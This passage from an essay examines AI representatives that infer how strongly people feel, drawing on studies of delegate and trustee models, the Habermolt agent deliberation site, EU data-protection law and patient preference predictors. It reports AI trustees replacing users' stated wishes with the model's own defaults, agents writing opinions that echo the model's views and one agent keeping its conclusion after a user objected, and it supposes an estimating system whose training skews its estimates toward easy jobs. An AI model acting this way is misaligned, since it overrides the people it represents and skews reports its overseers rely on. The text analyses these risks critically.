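An AI representative might have to choose between Rosa's wishes and her interests on every issue. In politics, delegates act on what people want, while trustees act on what they judge to be in people's interest. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, when he told voters in Bristol that a representative who sacrifices his judgement to their opinion betrays them.

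*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu et al., 2025) compared the two roles using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, which newer models have since overtaken. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. Acting for each person, the four models voted on ten contested policies, such as more immigration and a higher minimum wage, and on five where experts largely agree. Those five were limiting carbon emissions, vaccinating schoolchildren, fluoridating water, allowing genetically modified food and keeping tariffs low.

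As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how good a yes and a no would be for that person, and the researchers worked out the vote from the scores. In one version, the model gave short-term and long-term scores, which the researchers combined in a weighted average. In another, it scored six five-year periods, and each period counted for a fixed fraction of the one before. With a fraction of 0.5, the last period counts for 1/32 as much as the first, and with a fraction of 1, all six count equally.

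Maria is an imaginary Republican who lives with her elderly parents. Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. Acting as her trustee, it scored a yes vote at 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and a no vote at 75 and 50. The two votes tie at 62.5 if both terms count equally, so the trustee votes yes if the researchers give more weight to the long term and no if they give more weight to the short term.

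Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without giving it a biography. These default stances leaned liberal on the contested policies. The table shows how often votes on those policies matched the model's default.

| Model | As delegate | As trustee favouring the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
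| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Average support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59% to 92%. These figures may not reflect only the long term. As printed, the paper's two formulas use the same symbol in opposite directions, and the researchers averaged the results at each value of that symbol. Unless they reversed one formula, the averages include some short-term votes.

On policies where experts agree, the trustees mostly moved towards the experts' view. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Across these policies, agreement with experts rose by 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and 4 for Claude Haiku, but fell slightly for GPT-4o mini. In one wording of the tariff question, GPT-4o mini's trustee votes supported higher tariffs for 97% of the profiles, against both the experts' view and the model's own default.

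The changes differed by party and income. On contested policies, Republicans' votes matched the default 19% of the time with a delegate and about 62% with a trustee, while Democrats' fell from 92% to 86%. The gap between the parties shrank from 73 points to 24. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000. The votes are consistent both with trustees correcting for poorer people's low expectations, as a defender might say, and with trustees overriding their politics, as a critic might say.

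### What imaginary voters can't show

Fulay and colleagues conclude that trustees move towards expert opinion where there is a consensus and towards the model's own bias where there isn't. But these may be the same effect. On the five consensus policies, each worded in two ways, the four models' defaults matched the experts in 39 of 40 cases. A model that replaced everyone's views with its own would therefore appear to follow the experts on those policies and its own bias on the rest. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test issues on which a model's default contradicts the experts.

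Expert agreement on a policy doesn't show that it is good for a particular person. Free trade may benefit a country even if a steelworker loses his job because of it. An AI trustee that voted for lower tariffs on his behalf would agree with most economists but might be acting against his interests.

The scores can also leave out what people value. GPT-4o predicted that Margaret, another imaginary Republican, would vote against a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it scored yes at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, and no at 50 and 40, so yes wins however the researchers weight the two. The vote changed because the trustee scores counted her money and health instead of her principles. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences are informative because people construct them from their values, norms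 and reasons. A trustee that gave weight to Margaret's values might still vote no.

The experiment used the scores only to choose between yes and no, but a weighted vote could also use the gap between them to measure intensity. Margaret's long-term gap is 50 points, so such a vote would count her as a strong supporter of a pension that her delegate would have voted against.

None of this can show whether trustees serve real people's interests. The people were imaginary, so nobody could check how they would have voted or how they would have fared after thirty years. Fulay and colleagues suggest finding out whether real people endorse trustee reasoning once they understand the trade-offs.

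If people did endorse it, that would change the moral question, because paternalism requires a lack of consent. Some employees agree in advance to put part of their future pay rises into a pension, knowing they would be reluctant to do it later. A real Maria could tell her representative to favour her long-term health over her short-term budget, but to leave her religious views alone. The representative would then be using its own judgement because she had asked it to. Consent protects people less well if they expect little, since they may agree to whatever terms the operator suggests.

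## Accountability: seeing, correcting and contesting an inferred weight

Maria can tell her representative to leave her religious views alone, but she also needs a way to check whether it did. Similarly, if an AI estimates Rosa's and the other tenants' intensity at 1.2, the drivers win, and Rosa can't object to an estimate she doesn't know about.

To challenge her inferred weight, Rosa would have to see it and learn what it is based on, perhaps old survey answers or the fact that she stopped complaining to her landlord. She would need a way to correct it, or to withdraw it and say for herself how strongly she feels. She would also need to know which person or office is responsible for mistakes, must reply to her, and can order a recount.

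A stated intensity meets most of these requirements by default. If Rosa ticks "a little" on a form, she knows who gave the answer and why. An official can still misuse her answer, for example by converting "a little" into an unreasonable number, but she can compare that number with what she ticked.

It is often unclear who is responsible for an inferred intensity. One company trained the language model, another wrote the instructions for turning a resident's records into a number, the town bought the service, and an official used the result. When Rosa complains, each can blame the others. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes how public bodies end up in this position. They have few technical staff, so they write loose specifications that vendors interpret freely, and they routinely waive their right to audit the software or barely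 use it. The simplest remedy is probably for the town to take responsibility for every number as if its own staff had calculated it by hand.

Letting people correct their numbers also lets them exaggerate as easily as they could on a plain scale. If Rosa can change 1.2 to 3 just by saying so, a driver can change 1 to 3. The town could accept only corrections of fact, such as the number of rooms with mould, and have the AI estimate again. But Rosa may agree with the AI about the mould and disagree about how much it matters. A budget of credits would limit exaggeration, but Rosa would then have to do the work that inference was supposed to save her. Human review would be practical for forty tenants but not for a million voters.

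### Showing people what an estimate rests on

*Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) presents a teaching tool that shows one way to explain an estimate. An AI interviewer talked to 90 people in the United States about their lives and their views on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers. A student writes a policy, and GPT-4.1 predicts from 0 to 100 how much each interviewee would support it. Clicking on an interviewee plays 60 to 90 seconds of that person explaining their views in their own voice. A tenant who heard her own words played back this way could tell at once if the AI had taken a joke seriously.

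The clips can also mislead listeners, because GPT-4.1 chooses passages that support its prediction even when the prediction is wrong. Predictions agreed with the positions interviewees had stated beforehand 82% of the time on average, so this could happen in about 18% of cases. The tool also doesn't show the reasoning the model wrote before giving its score. For a real decision, it would be fairer to play the strongest passage against the prediction too.

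Even a perfect explanation of Rosa's weight of 1.2 wouldn't show whether the town had treated her fairly, because a weight matters only in comparison with other people's. If the AI had given the drivers 0.5, her 1.2 would have been enough. She would need to see at least the average weight for each camp, and somebody independent would have to check the individual records, since her neighbours have good reasons to keep them private. Weinberg suggests showing participants how a system categorised their input, letting them flag misrepresentations, and having independent auditors help produce records of how it weighted or discarded what people said.

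### Habermolt

These proposals assume that people will check what an AI has said for them and correct it. The most direct evidence on this comes from Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, by May 2026.

An agent begins by interviewing its user. It is instructed to chat naturally, ask one question at a time and save anything meaningful about the person's values. It keeps these notes in a text document called its memory, which it uses in every deliberation. The agent's choices about what to ask and what to write down can both affect the result. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, give the example of a parent discussing a social media ban for under-15s. The parent leans towards a ban when asked how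 worried they are about children's mental health online, but against it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

The user can then send the agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them about that topic. Otherwise, the agent checks the open deliberations on a schedule the user sets, joins those it judges it knows enough about, and writes an opinion from memory, so the user may not know that the deliberation exists.

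Agents can read all the opinions in a deliberation and propose statements that the whole group might accept. Every agent ranks all the proposed statements, and the platform picks a winner by the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time and can find a winner even when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If someone adds a statement later, the platform places it in the middle of each existing ranking until the agents next check in, so a person's ranking can temporarily include a judgement that neither they nor their agent has made.

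These rankings are ordinal, so Habermolt doesn't give anyone's view extra weight. Strength of feeling enters through the wording of the opinions, where an agent can still get it wrong.

Low and colleagues compared the winning statements from ten Habermolt deliberations with those produced by nine other methods. Two language models judged the statements using each agent's profile of its user and its opinion. They rated Habermolt's statements the most representative. Compared with a statement that an AI wrote in one go from all the opinions, Habermolt's won 62% of the time according to one judge and 93% according to the other. But Habermolt's statements were vague, scoring only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from an AI told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges had no direct input from the users, so the test measures how well the statements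 fit the agents' notes about people, which may differ from what those people think.

Low and colleagues found that opinions agents wrote without their users were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. They measured this with cosine similarity, which compares the content of two texts and equals 1 when they match completely.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity within a deliberation | Opinions |
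|---|---|---|
| From memory, hosted by Habermolt | 0.745 | 766 |
| Hosted elsewhere by the user | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes about a user didn't help. If anything, they were associated with slightly more similar opinions (a correlation of 0.15). Low and colleagues suggest that the model's own view of a topic replaces the user's.

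However, the interview group has only 33 opinions, and the comparison wasn't randomised, so people who sit through an interview about a topic may have had more distinctive views on it to begin with. Similar opinions may also be accurate, since people sometimes agree, but the identical openings are harder to explain that way.

### How often users corrected their agents

Users can edit anything their agent has produced. They can rewrite an opinion by hand, tell the agent what is wrong and have it try again, or withdraw the opinion, and the platform immediately recalculates the result. They also get a weekly email about their agent's activity. A language model scores the actions they haven't reviewed for the risk of misrepresenting them, and the email leads with the riskiest one and links to the page for correcting it.

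Of the 91 users whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, 8 had ever revised one. Yet 18% of the opinions had changed at least once. That seems like a lot for so few people, and some of the changes may have come from the agents, which can also update opinions when they check in.

Many of the other 83 users may never have looked, so this doesn't show that they were satisfied. Low and Duys think people didn't check mainly because nothing depended on the result. People might check more often if the result affected their rent, for example. Low and Duys had planned the correction step as an afterthought but came to think it was the most important part. In their experience, getting people to come back at all was at least as hard as representing them or combining their views.

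The weekly email has a weakness too, because the model that checks for misrepresentation compares the agent's actions with the agent's memory. If the agent misunderstood Rosa in the interview and then argued faithfully from its notes, the model would not detect the mistake.

When users did object, some tried to fix exaggerated strength. One user had a description of AI as "essential" infrastructure changed to "supporting". Another edited a claim that something should "always" be exposed, replacing "always" with "generally" and adding narrow exceptions for national security. Other users wanted to add a position that the agent had left out, or complained about the style, including one who said they didn't even know what the text was saying. The exaggeration may come partly from Habermolt's instructions, which require agents to open with a clear claim and ban hedging phrases such as "on the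 other hand". These instructions are meant to prevent bland answers, but they could easily make a mild preference sound like a strong one.

This evidence comes from just 15 complaints, about half of them prompted by an email that pointed users to risky-looking opinions. The complaints were made in 12 exchanges between a user and an agent. Nine of these exchanges ended with a saved revision, and in two of those nine the user had added substantial passages by hand. In one of the other three, a user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent agreed that it had but kept its conclusion in favour of world government, and the user gave up.

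Most corrections of an opinion also updated the agent's memory, which should improve its future opinions, but they didn't change what it had already said in similar deliberations. The user has to find and fix each of those statements alone, which takes longer the more active the agent has been. Habermolt also can't distinguish a user who is correcting the agent from one who has changed their mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking the user, since only a correction of the agent shows that something went wrong.

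An accurate memory isn't enough either, because what representatives read can sway them. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, a political scientist found this when an AI delegate reversed its recommendation.

If people corrected inferred weights as rarely as this, many mistakes would go uncorrected. Suppose the AI gives each of the forty tenants a weight of 1.2 when their true intensity is 3. B would win only if at least seven of them corrected it. At Habermolt's rate of 8 in 91, three or four would. They would probably be tenants with time to spare rather than the care worker on night shifts.

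### Letting the AI draft and the person confirm

In a mixed design, the AI drafts an intensity and the person confirms or changes it. This might keep most of the convenience of inference while making clear whose number it is. Rosa might get a message saying that the damp seems to matter to her about twice as much as the playground, which is easier to judge than the number 1.2 alone. If she accepts it, the number is hers, much like a letter that someone else typed and she signed.

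The design depends on what happens when she doesn't reply. Habermolt counts an opinion unless the user changes it, so it treats silence as approval. Defaults like this can strongly affect people's answers. *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, a 2003 paper by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, reports an online experiment in which 42% of people agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when there was no default. Most people who had to opt in therefore kept the default, and the group's answers were a poor guide to what they would choose if they had to decide. People might be even more likely to leave an unfamiliar number like 1.2 unchanged, since organ donation is a yes-or-no choice that many have at least heard about.

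Counting only confirmed drafts would avoid mistaking silence for consent, but low turnout would again be a problem. If residents responded as rarely as Vanguard's investors did, the town would ignore nearly everyone.

A compromise is to give everyone an ordinary vote with a weight of 1 and use the AI's draft only if the person confirms it. If the AI drafts 3 for each of the forty tenants and 1 for each of the sixty drivers, B wins once 11 tenants confirm, and if nobody replies, the result is a normal majority vote. This seems to me the safest version because nobody loses their ordinary vote by neglecting a message. It still favours people who read their messages, and it gives everyone a reason to confirm a draft that is too high and dispute one that is too low.

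Residents may also confirm a number because the AI suggested it. A tenant who would have said 3 without a draft might see 1.4, decide it sounds about right and confirm it. The town could test for this by asking a random sample of residents for their own number before showing them the AI's. In a trial, it could also randomly show some residents a slightly higher draft and others a slightly lower one. If their answers rose and fell with the drafts, confirmation would be weak evidence of how strongly they felt. Habermolt can't test this, because its users didn't receive different drafts at random.

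### When the same system estimates and decides

Suppose the AI that estimates everyone's preference intensity also manages the town's repairs, and its operators judge it by how many projects it finishes on time. Resurfacing a car park takes a week, while curing the damp in a block of flats takes months. An estimate of 1.4 for the tenants leads to the easy job and 1.6 leads to the hard one, and the evidence about the tenants is unlikely to show which estimate is right. If developers train the system on its completion record, training could favour low estimates without anyone intending it.

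A human official can have the same conflict of interest, but would find it hard to adjust thousands of residents' numbers by a few per cent each. An AI could do this in every close decision, and each estimate would look reasonable on its own. Operators also have conflicts of interest. Weinberg warns that private companies now decide which voices their tools bring forward and how they frame trade-offs, without any democratic mandate. Low and Duys add that when people never return to correct an agent, it stops representing them and reflects the company that built the underlying model.

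As a precaution, an organisation separate from the one carrying out the work could estimate the weights and publish the totals before the system doing the work could influence them. An auditor would then repeat the calculation from the same records. This would deal with an incentive to cheat, but it might not remove a bias that the models share. The agents that Habermolt users hosted elsewhere presumably ran on a wider range of models, yet their opinions were as similar to each other as those of the platform's own agents. If models from different companies understate the same people's concerns, checking with a second model would not reveal the mistake. Interviewing a random sample of tenants would be a better check.

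### What European data-protection law provides

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some power over what others infer about them. It prohibits the use of sensitive data, including data revealing political opinions, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022, the Court of Justice of the EU held in case C-184/20 that this rule also covers sensitive information that someone could deduce from other data. A Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his private interests, and an official website would have published details including his partner's name. The name could indirectly reveal his sexual orientation, so it counted as sensitive.

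By the same reasoning, an estimate that someone strongly favours gun control would probably be sensitive even if an AI had inferred it from shopping records. It is less clear that Rosa's preference for dry flats over a smooth car park is a political opinion.

The GDPR also lets people have inaccurate data about them corrected. This works well for a wrong address, but there is no agreed true value for checking an intensity. EU regulators discussed a similar problem in their guidelines on profiling, revised in 2018. Their example was a patient whom a surgery's computer places in a group likely to develop heart disease. The label may be statistically correct even if the patient never becomes ill, but the patient can still add a statement to the record. Rosa could presumably add one too, though the law sets no rule for how much it should change the weight inferred for her.

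Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. If such a decision is allowed because the person agreed to it, they can demand human involvement and contest the result. Case C-634/21 (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores and passes them to lenders. The EU Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the agency could have escaped the rule because the lender formally made the decision, and the lender might not have been able to explain the score.

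So if a town buys its weights from a vendor, an official's signature at the end wouldn't necessarily take the vendor's estimates outside Article 22. But Rosa would also have to show that her weight affected her significantly. Raising only her weight, from 1.2 to 3, would lift the tenants' total from 48 to 49.8, and the drivers would still win with 60. The harm came from forty wrong weights together, and rights that each person exercises alone are badly suited to correcting it. Neither judgment was about voting, and a court might take a stricter view if the law had promised Rosa a vote and an AI had reduced it.

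People can also use the GDPR to find out what data a system holds about them and how it makes decisions, though this may take a lawsuit. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, six Uber drivers asked for their data and for information about how the company's systems handled matching, pricing and ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber, and the ride-hailing company Ola in a similar case, to hand over specified data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions.

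These rules may change. The European Commission has proposed amendments in a package called the Digital Omnibus, and the Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 that the member states' governments had agreed their position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The amendments weren't yet law on 24 November, when Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported that negotiations couldn't begin until the European Parliament adopted its own position.

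The Commission's plan included changes to Article 22. The Council appears to have dropped them in an early draft, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. Negotiations could still bring them back.

Other changes could make inferred weights harder to challenge. The Commission's proposal might let companies refuse people who request data for purposes such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. A tenant collecting evidence against a council decision could also be refused. The EU Council's version sounds narrower. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, says an organisation could treat a request as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention", and gives the example of sending many near-identical requests only to cause harm.

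The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports a more worrying reading by the privacy group noyb, which says the Council's text would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in processing personal data for AI. On that reading, companies generally wouldn't need consent, though people could object in specific cases. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* explains that the Council has also backed an exception for sensitive data in developing and running AI systems, with added safeguards.

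Accounts of the position also differ on what would count as personal data. The Brussels Times reports that the definition stays the same, while noyb argues that data labelled with user IDs instead of names would regularly fall outside the law. Lewis Silkin describes a new article under which the same coded data could be personal for an organisation that can identify the people in it, but not for an independent recipient that can't. If the town sent coded records to its vendor, and the vendor qualified as such a recipient, it might owe Rosa no explanation. She would have to ask the town, which may not know how the vendor's model arrived at 1.2.

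## Whether people have a right to speak for their own priorities

So far, Rosa's best reason for wanting a say has been that the AI might get her wrong. Suppose instead that a model predicts exactly what each of the hundred people would say if they were asked today and answered honestly, and that the tenants never got used to the damp, so each of them would say 3. The drivers would still say 1, so the tenants get their repairs, as they would have after a survey. Would anything be lost by not asking them?

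An instrumentalist, who values a procedure only for its results, would say that people have no right to speak for their own priorities. On this view, Rosa's interest is in her son's cough stopping, and filling in a form would take up part of her evening without changing the outcome.

A real town could know that its model was perfect only by asking many people and comparing their answers with its predictions, so it would have to keep asking some people. But the imaginary case separates objections to bad predictions, which better models could resolve, from objections to prediction itself.

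It also depends on what the model is supposed to predict. A BMJ blog post describes ethicists, clinicians and computer scientists who wanted to build a model to help with decisions about resuscitation. They soon had trouble deciding whether it should predict the instruction a patient had on file or the one the patient would have wanted on file. In Rosa's case, the model predicts the answer she would give.

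### Making up one's mind

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran argues that saying what you think is partly a way of making up your mind. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you look at the sky instead of searching your head for a belief. If someone asks Rosa whether the damp matters more to her than a playground, she thinks about her son's cough and about where he could play. Her answer is a conclusion, so other people can ask her to defend it, but it would make no sense to ask her to defend her blood pressure. Moran contrasts this with someone in therapy who accepts, on good evidence, that she is angry with a dead parent but doesn't feel the anger as her own, and so knows about it only in the way her therapist does.

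Moran was writing about self-knowledge rather than voting, but his argument applies to the perfect model. If nobody asks Rosa, she may never weigh the damp against the playground. The model can correctly predict what she would conclude, but she hasn't concluded it. Similarly, a model might correctly predict that a man would accept a marriage proposal, but he isn't engaged until somebody proposes and he says yes.

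The argument is stronger for issues many people have never thought about, such as a federal spending cap, than for those on which they have already made up their minds, as Rosa probably has about the damp after living with it for years. People's answers on unfamiliar issues may also depend on which other issues are on the list, so a perfect model would have several correct predictions and someone would have to choose between them.

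Even then, Rosa could decide her priorities privately and the town could predict what she decided. Moran's argument gives her a reason to think about the question, but it doesn't by itself show that the town has to hear the answer from her.

The marriage example suggests what that might be, because saying yes does something as well as reporting a state of mind. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock make this point about advance directives, in which patients set out what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, quote their view that directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient who signs one exercises authority over her own treatment. Proof that she would have signed it if given the form doesn't have the same standing.

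Spending credits under quadratic voting is an act of this kind, because Rosa gives up votes on the library to cast more on the damp. Ticking "a great deal" on a rating scale commits her to nothing, so it is closer to a report, which a perfect prediction could more easily replace. The argument is therefore stronger for votes and budgets than for rating scales.

### What a vote does besides choosing

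In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) conclude that AI representatives seem a bad idea on first principles, even if they work well, because democracy does more than match policies to preferences. They accept that such representatives might follow people's wishes more faithfully than politicians do, and they think the experiment is worth running.

They list three features of democracy that are valuable whatever the results. Equality means every citizen has a right to contribute equally to the decisions that control political power. Authorisation means officials act with the people's permission and answer to them. Participation gives people a chance to develop civic virtue, which they can't do by leaving politics to a machine. They also list three ways democracy is valuable for its results. It helps people with opposed interests live together, lets them change their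 minds by dealing with one another, and pools what they know.

Some of these objections would apply more strongly than others if the model were perfect. Losers of an ordinary vote can count the hands, but the drivers, a majority that has just lost, would have to take the town's word that a model found the tenants cared three times as much. Lazar and Manuali say that a procedure for settling conflicts has to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge, and that language models can't meet this standard now and may never do so. But the drivers couldn't verify the tenants' ratings in a survey either, so the objection that they can't check the result counts against weighting votes by intensity at all, and only partly against inferring the weights.

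Hearing from other people can also change someone's mind. A driver who heard Rosa describe her son's asthma might lower his rating from 1 to 0.5. The town could have the model predict what everyone would say after such a meeting, but without the meeting, the driver would still think the car park should have won. Lazar and Manuali value the experience of seeing a dispute from someone else's side, as well as the better preferences it produces. People don't get that experience by filling in a form alone, so this is an argument for meetings rather than questionnaires.

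The instrumentalist can also say that people learn little civic virtue from ticking boxes, and that the care worker on night shifts learns none from a meeting they miss.

Equality and authorisation are harder for the instrumentalist to dismiss. The result would still depend on Rosa's views, because the model's number would change if she changed her mind. But she couldn't abstain in protest or put her neighbours' cause ahead of her own unless the model's operator had provided for it. The operator, unlike Rosa, could also switch the system off. Republican political philosophers compare this kind of position to that of a slave who can do as he likes only because his kind master lets him.

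If that is the loss, giving Rosa a standing power to step in, speak for herself and have her answer count could remedy it, even if she rarely used that power. She wouldn't need to fill in a questionnaire for every decision. Lazar and Manuali add that the democratic values matter much more when a state uses force than when a company writes rules for a chatbot. By the same reasoning, the power to step in matters more for taxes and evictions than for bin collection days.

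### Having one's word discounted

The philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker's word too little credit because of a prejudice about people like them. One of her examples is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury in 1930s Alabama disbelieves Tom Robinson, a black man, although the evidence shows he is innocent. The jury wrongs him both by convicting him and by refusing to believe him when he knows the truth and tells it.

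If the model were perfect, nobody would have to discount Rosa's word, because anything she said would match the prediction. But Fricker also discusses people whom nobody asks because others are prejudiced and assume their word is worthless. The tenants would have this complaint if the town surveyed the drivers but used a model for the tenants because it assumed that people in run-down flats are poor judges, even if the model's numbers were right. They would not have this complaint if the town used the model for everyone.

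Fricker also borrows the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between sources of information and informants. If a guest comes in dripping wet and you infer that it's raining, he is a source of information, as a wet umbrella would be. If he tells you that it's raining, he is an informant. Such inferences are fine, but it wrongs people to treat them only as sources when they could have told you themselves. A town that read everyone's records and never asked would wrong all its residents in this way, though much less seriously than Tom Robinson was wronged. The instrumentalist will reply that a council shows Rosa more respect by curing the damp than by having her complete a questionnaire and then ignoring it.

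Fricker's account matters more for real models, because their predictions will often conflict with what people say. Suppose Rosa says 3 and the model predicts 1.2. An official could trust the model over Rosa without being prejudiced, since people do exaggerate. But Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes. If officials always sided with the model, they would probably wrong those people more often. Fricker doesn't count an innocent mistake as testimonial injustice, but these mistakes would be hard to call innocent if officials knew about the pattern and carried on.

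### Patients who can't answer

Medicine has long had a version of this debate. According to Funer and Hempeler, about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when a key decision comes up. A surrogate, usually a relative, then has to decide for them. Under the standard of substituted judgement, the surrogate tries to choose what the patient would have chosen.

Surrogates aren't very good at predicting what treatment patients would want. A 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler combined 16 studies in which patients said what they would choose in imaginary situations and surrogates guessed their answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that the studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 situations, such as being in a coma after a stroke. The surrogates were right 68% of the time.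 *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* notes that surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin appointed by law, and that discussing the subject beforehand made no significant difference.

Raw accuracy can make surrogates seem better at predicting than they are, as it did with the digital twins. In one scenario from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted with 96% accuracy whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. But 97.5% of the patients wanted it, so a surrogate who always guessed yes would have been more accurate.

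In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would estimate a patient's wishes from facts such as age, sex and religion. To build it, they would survey a large number of people about their characteristics and the treatment they would want, then look for patterns. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler thought hospitals could use the prediction in three ways. Hospitals could use it to inform a discussion between doctors and family, follow it unless the surrogate objected, or follow it unless there was a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values.

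Georg Starke and colleagues built the first working example of patient preference prediction with machine learning. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), they used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used data likely to be in medical records, and a third used more information about personal preferences. All three predicted people's choices more accurately than their own partners did, and the best was right 70.6% of the time.

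In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed further training a language model on material such as a patient's emails, blog posts and medical records, so that it could answer as the patient would have. They haven't yet completed a detailed prototype. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports that GPT-4 predicted choices between treatments with about 70% accuracy from a sample of earlier choices. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, cautions that it is still unclear whether models can predict how one patient differs from another.

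These accuracy figures are all for choices between options. They don't show whether surrogates or models know how strongly a patient feels.

### Is a correct guess a form of respect?

Early critics of the predictor said it would ignore a patient's own reasons. A 70-year-old churchgoer, for example, might get the treatment that most 70-year-old churchgoers want. Earp and colleagues designed the personal version partly to answer this criticism, but Annoni (2024) argues in *It is not about autonomy* that giving patients the "right" treatment isn't the same as respecting their autonomy. He would justify these tools by other benefits, such as honouring a patient's individual identity and easing the burden on relatives.

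Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of autonomy, which *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* uses to interpret a survey of German doctors. If autonomy is sovereignty, patients have it only when they decide for themselves, so neither a predictor nor a husband guessing what his wife would want can add to it. If autonomy is authenticity, a decision respects it by fitting the patient's preferences, so decisions based on a better predictor respect it more. Letting the perfect model decide for Rosa would fully respect her autonomy in the second sense but give her none in the first.

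Funer and Hempeler quote Earp and colleagues as accepting part of the criticism, that respect for autonomy can't be reduced to satisfying preferences. Both sides also accept a ranking widely used in medicine. Patients who can decide for themselves do so. For those who can't, a surrogate follows wishes the patient expressed earlier, then wishes inferred from the patient's life and values, and only then the patient's best interests.

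They disagree about where to put the effort. Funer and Hempeler want more of it to go into digital tools that help people record their wishes in advance. In their 2026 reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues answer that decades of campaigns for advance directives have had limited success. They cite a review that found no evidence that planning care in advance made patients more likely to get the care they wanted. They also reject the demand that a predictor understand a patient's reasons, arguing that a family benefits from knowing that a grandfather would refuse treatment in a coma even if they don't know exactly why.

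Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if the patient's emails reveal what she wanted, the family should read them instead of using a personal predictor, because training a model on them removes information about whether she was joking, who she was writing to and when. If the emails don't reveal what she wanted, the model will rely on what people in general say, but in a style that resembles hers. Marchegiani proposes having an AI find the relevant passages and show them word for word, sorted into those for and against the treatment.

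This seems right when the patient once said something definite. It is less convincing when there are hundreds of weak clues that would each mean little to a relative but might together point to an answer. Experiments can test whether a model combines such clues well, and the results from digital twins suggest that current models get less out of them than one would hope.

Earp and colleagues also say that their predictor shouldn't always predict what the patient would choose. If a patient would have refused an injection only because of a morbid fear of needles, they would give it to him, because that fits his deeper values. That may be sensible when treating a patient, but in a vote it would bring back paternalism, because the model would no longer be predicting what Rosa would say.

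### People nobody asked

The medical case for predicting patients' preferences begins when patients can't state them. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* states that doctors should be guided by the wishes of adults who have capacity, and that the question of what someone would have chosen comes up when they lose it. A surgeon who ran a predictor on a conscious patient instead of talking to her would wrong her even if the prediction was correct. A commentary, *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023), asks whether predictors might one day lead doctors to overrule competent patients too, but doesn't advocate this.

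A model that predicts a patient's wishes as well as her husband does may be good enough when he is the only alternative. But Rosa is awake and has a phone, so the model has to be compared with asking her, and no model described so far has come close to doing as well as asking people once. Medicine also tolerates prediction because nobody can get an answer from the patient in time. The town could get one from Rosa by sending her a message. If it didn't send one, to save money, and then used a model because it hadn't heard from her, it would have caused the lack of an answer that it used to justify the model.

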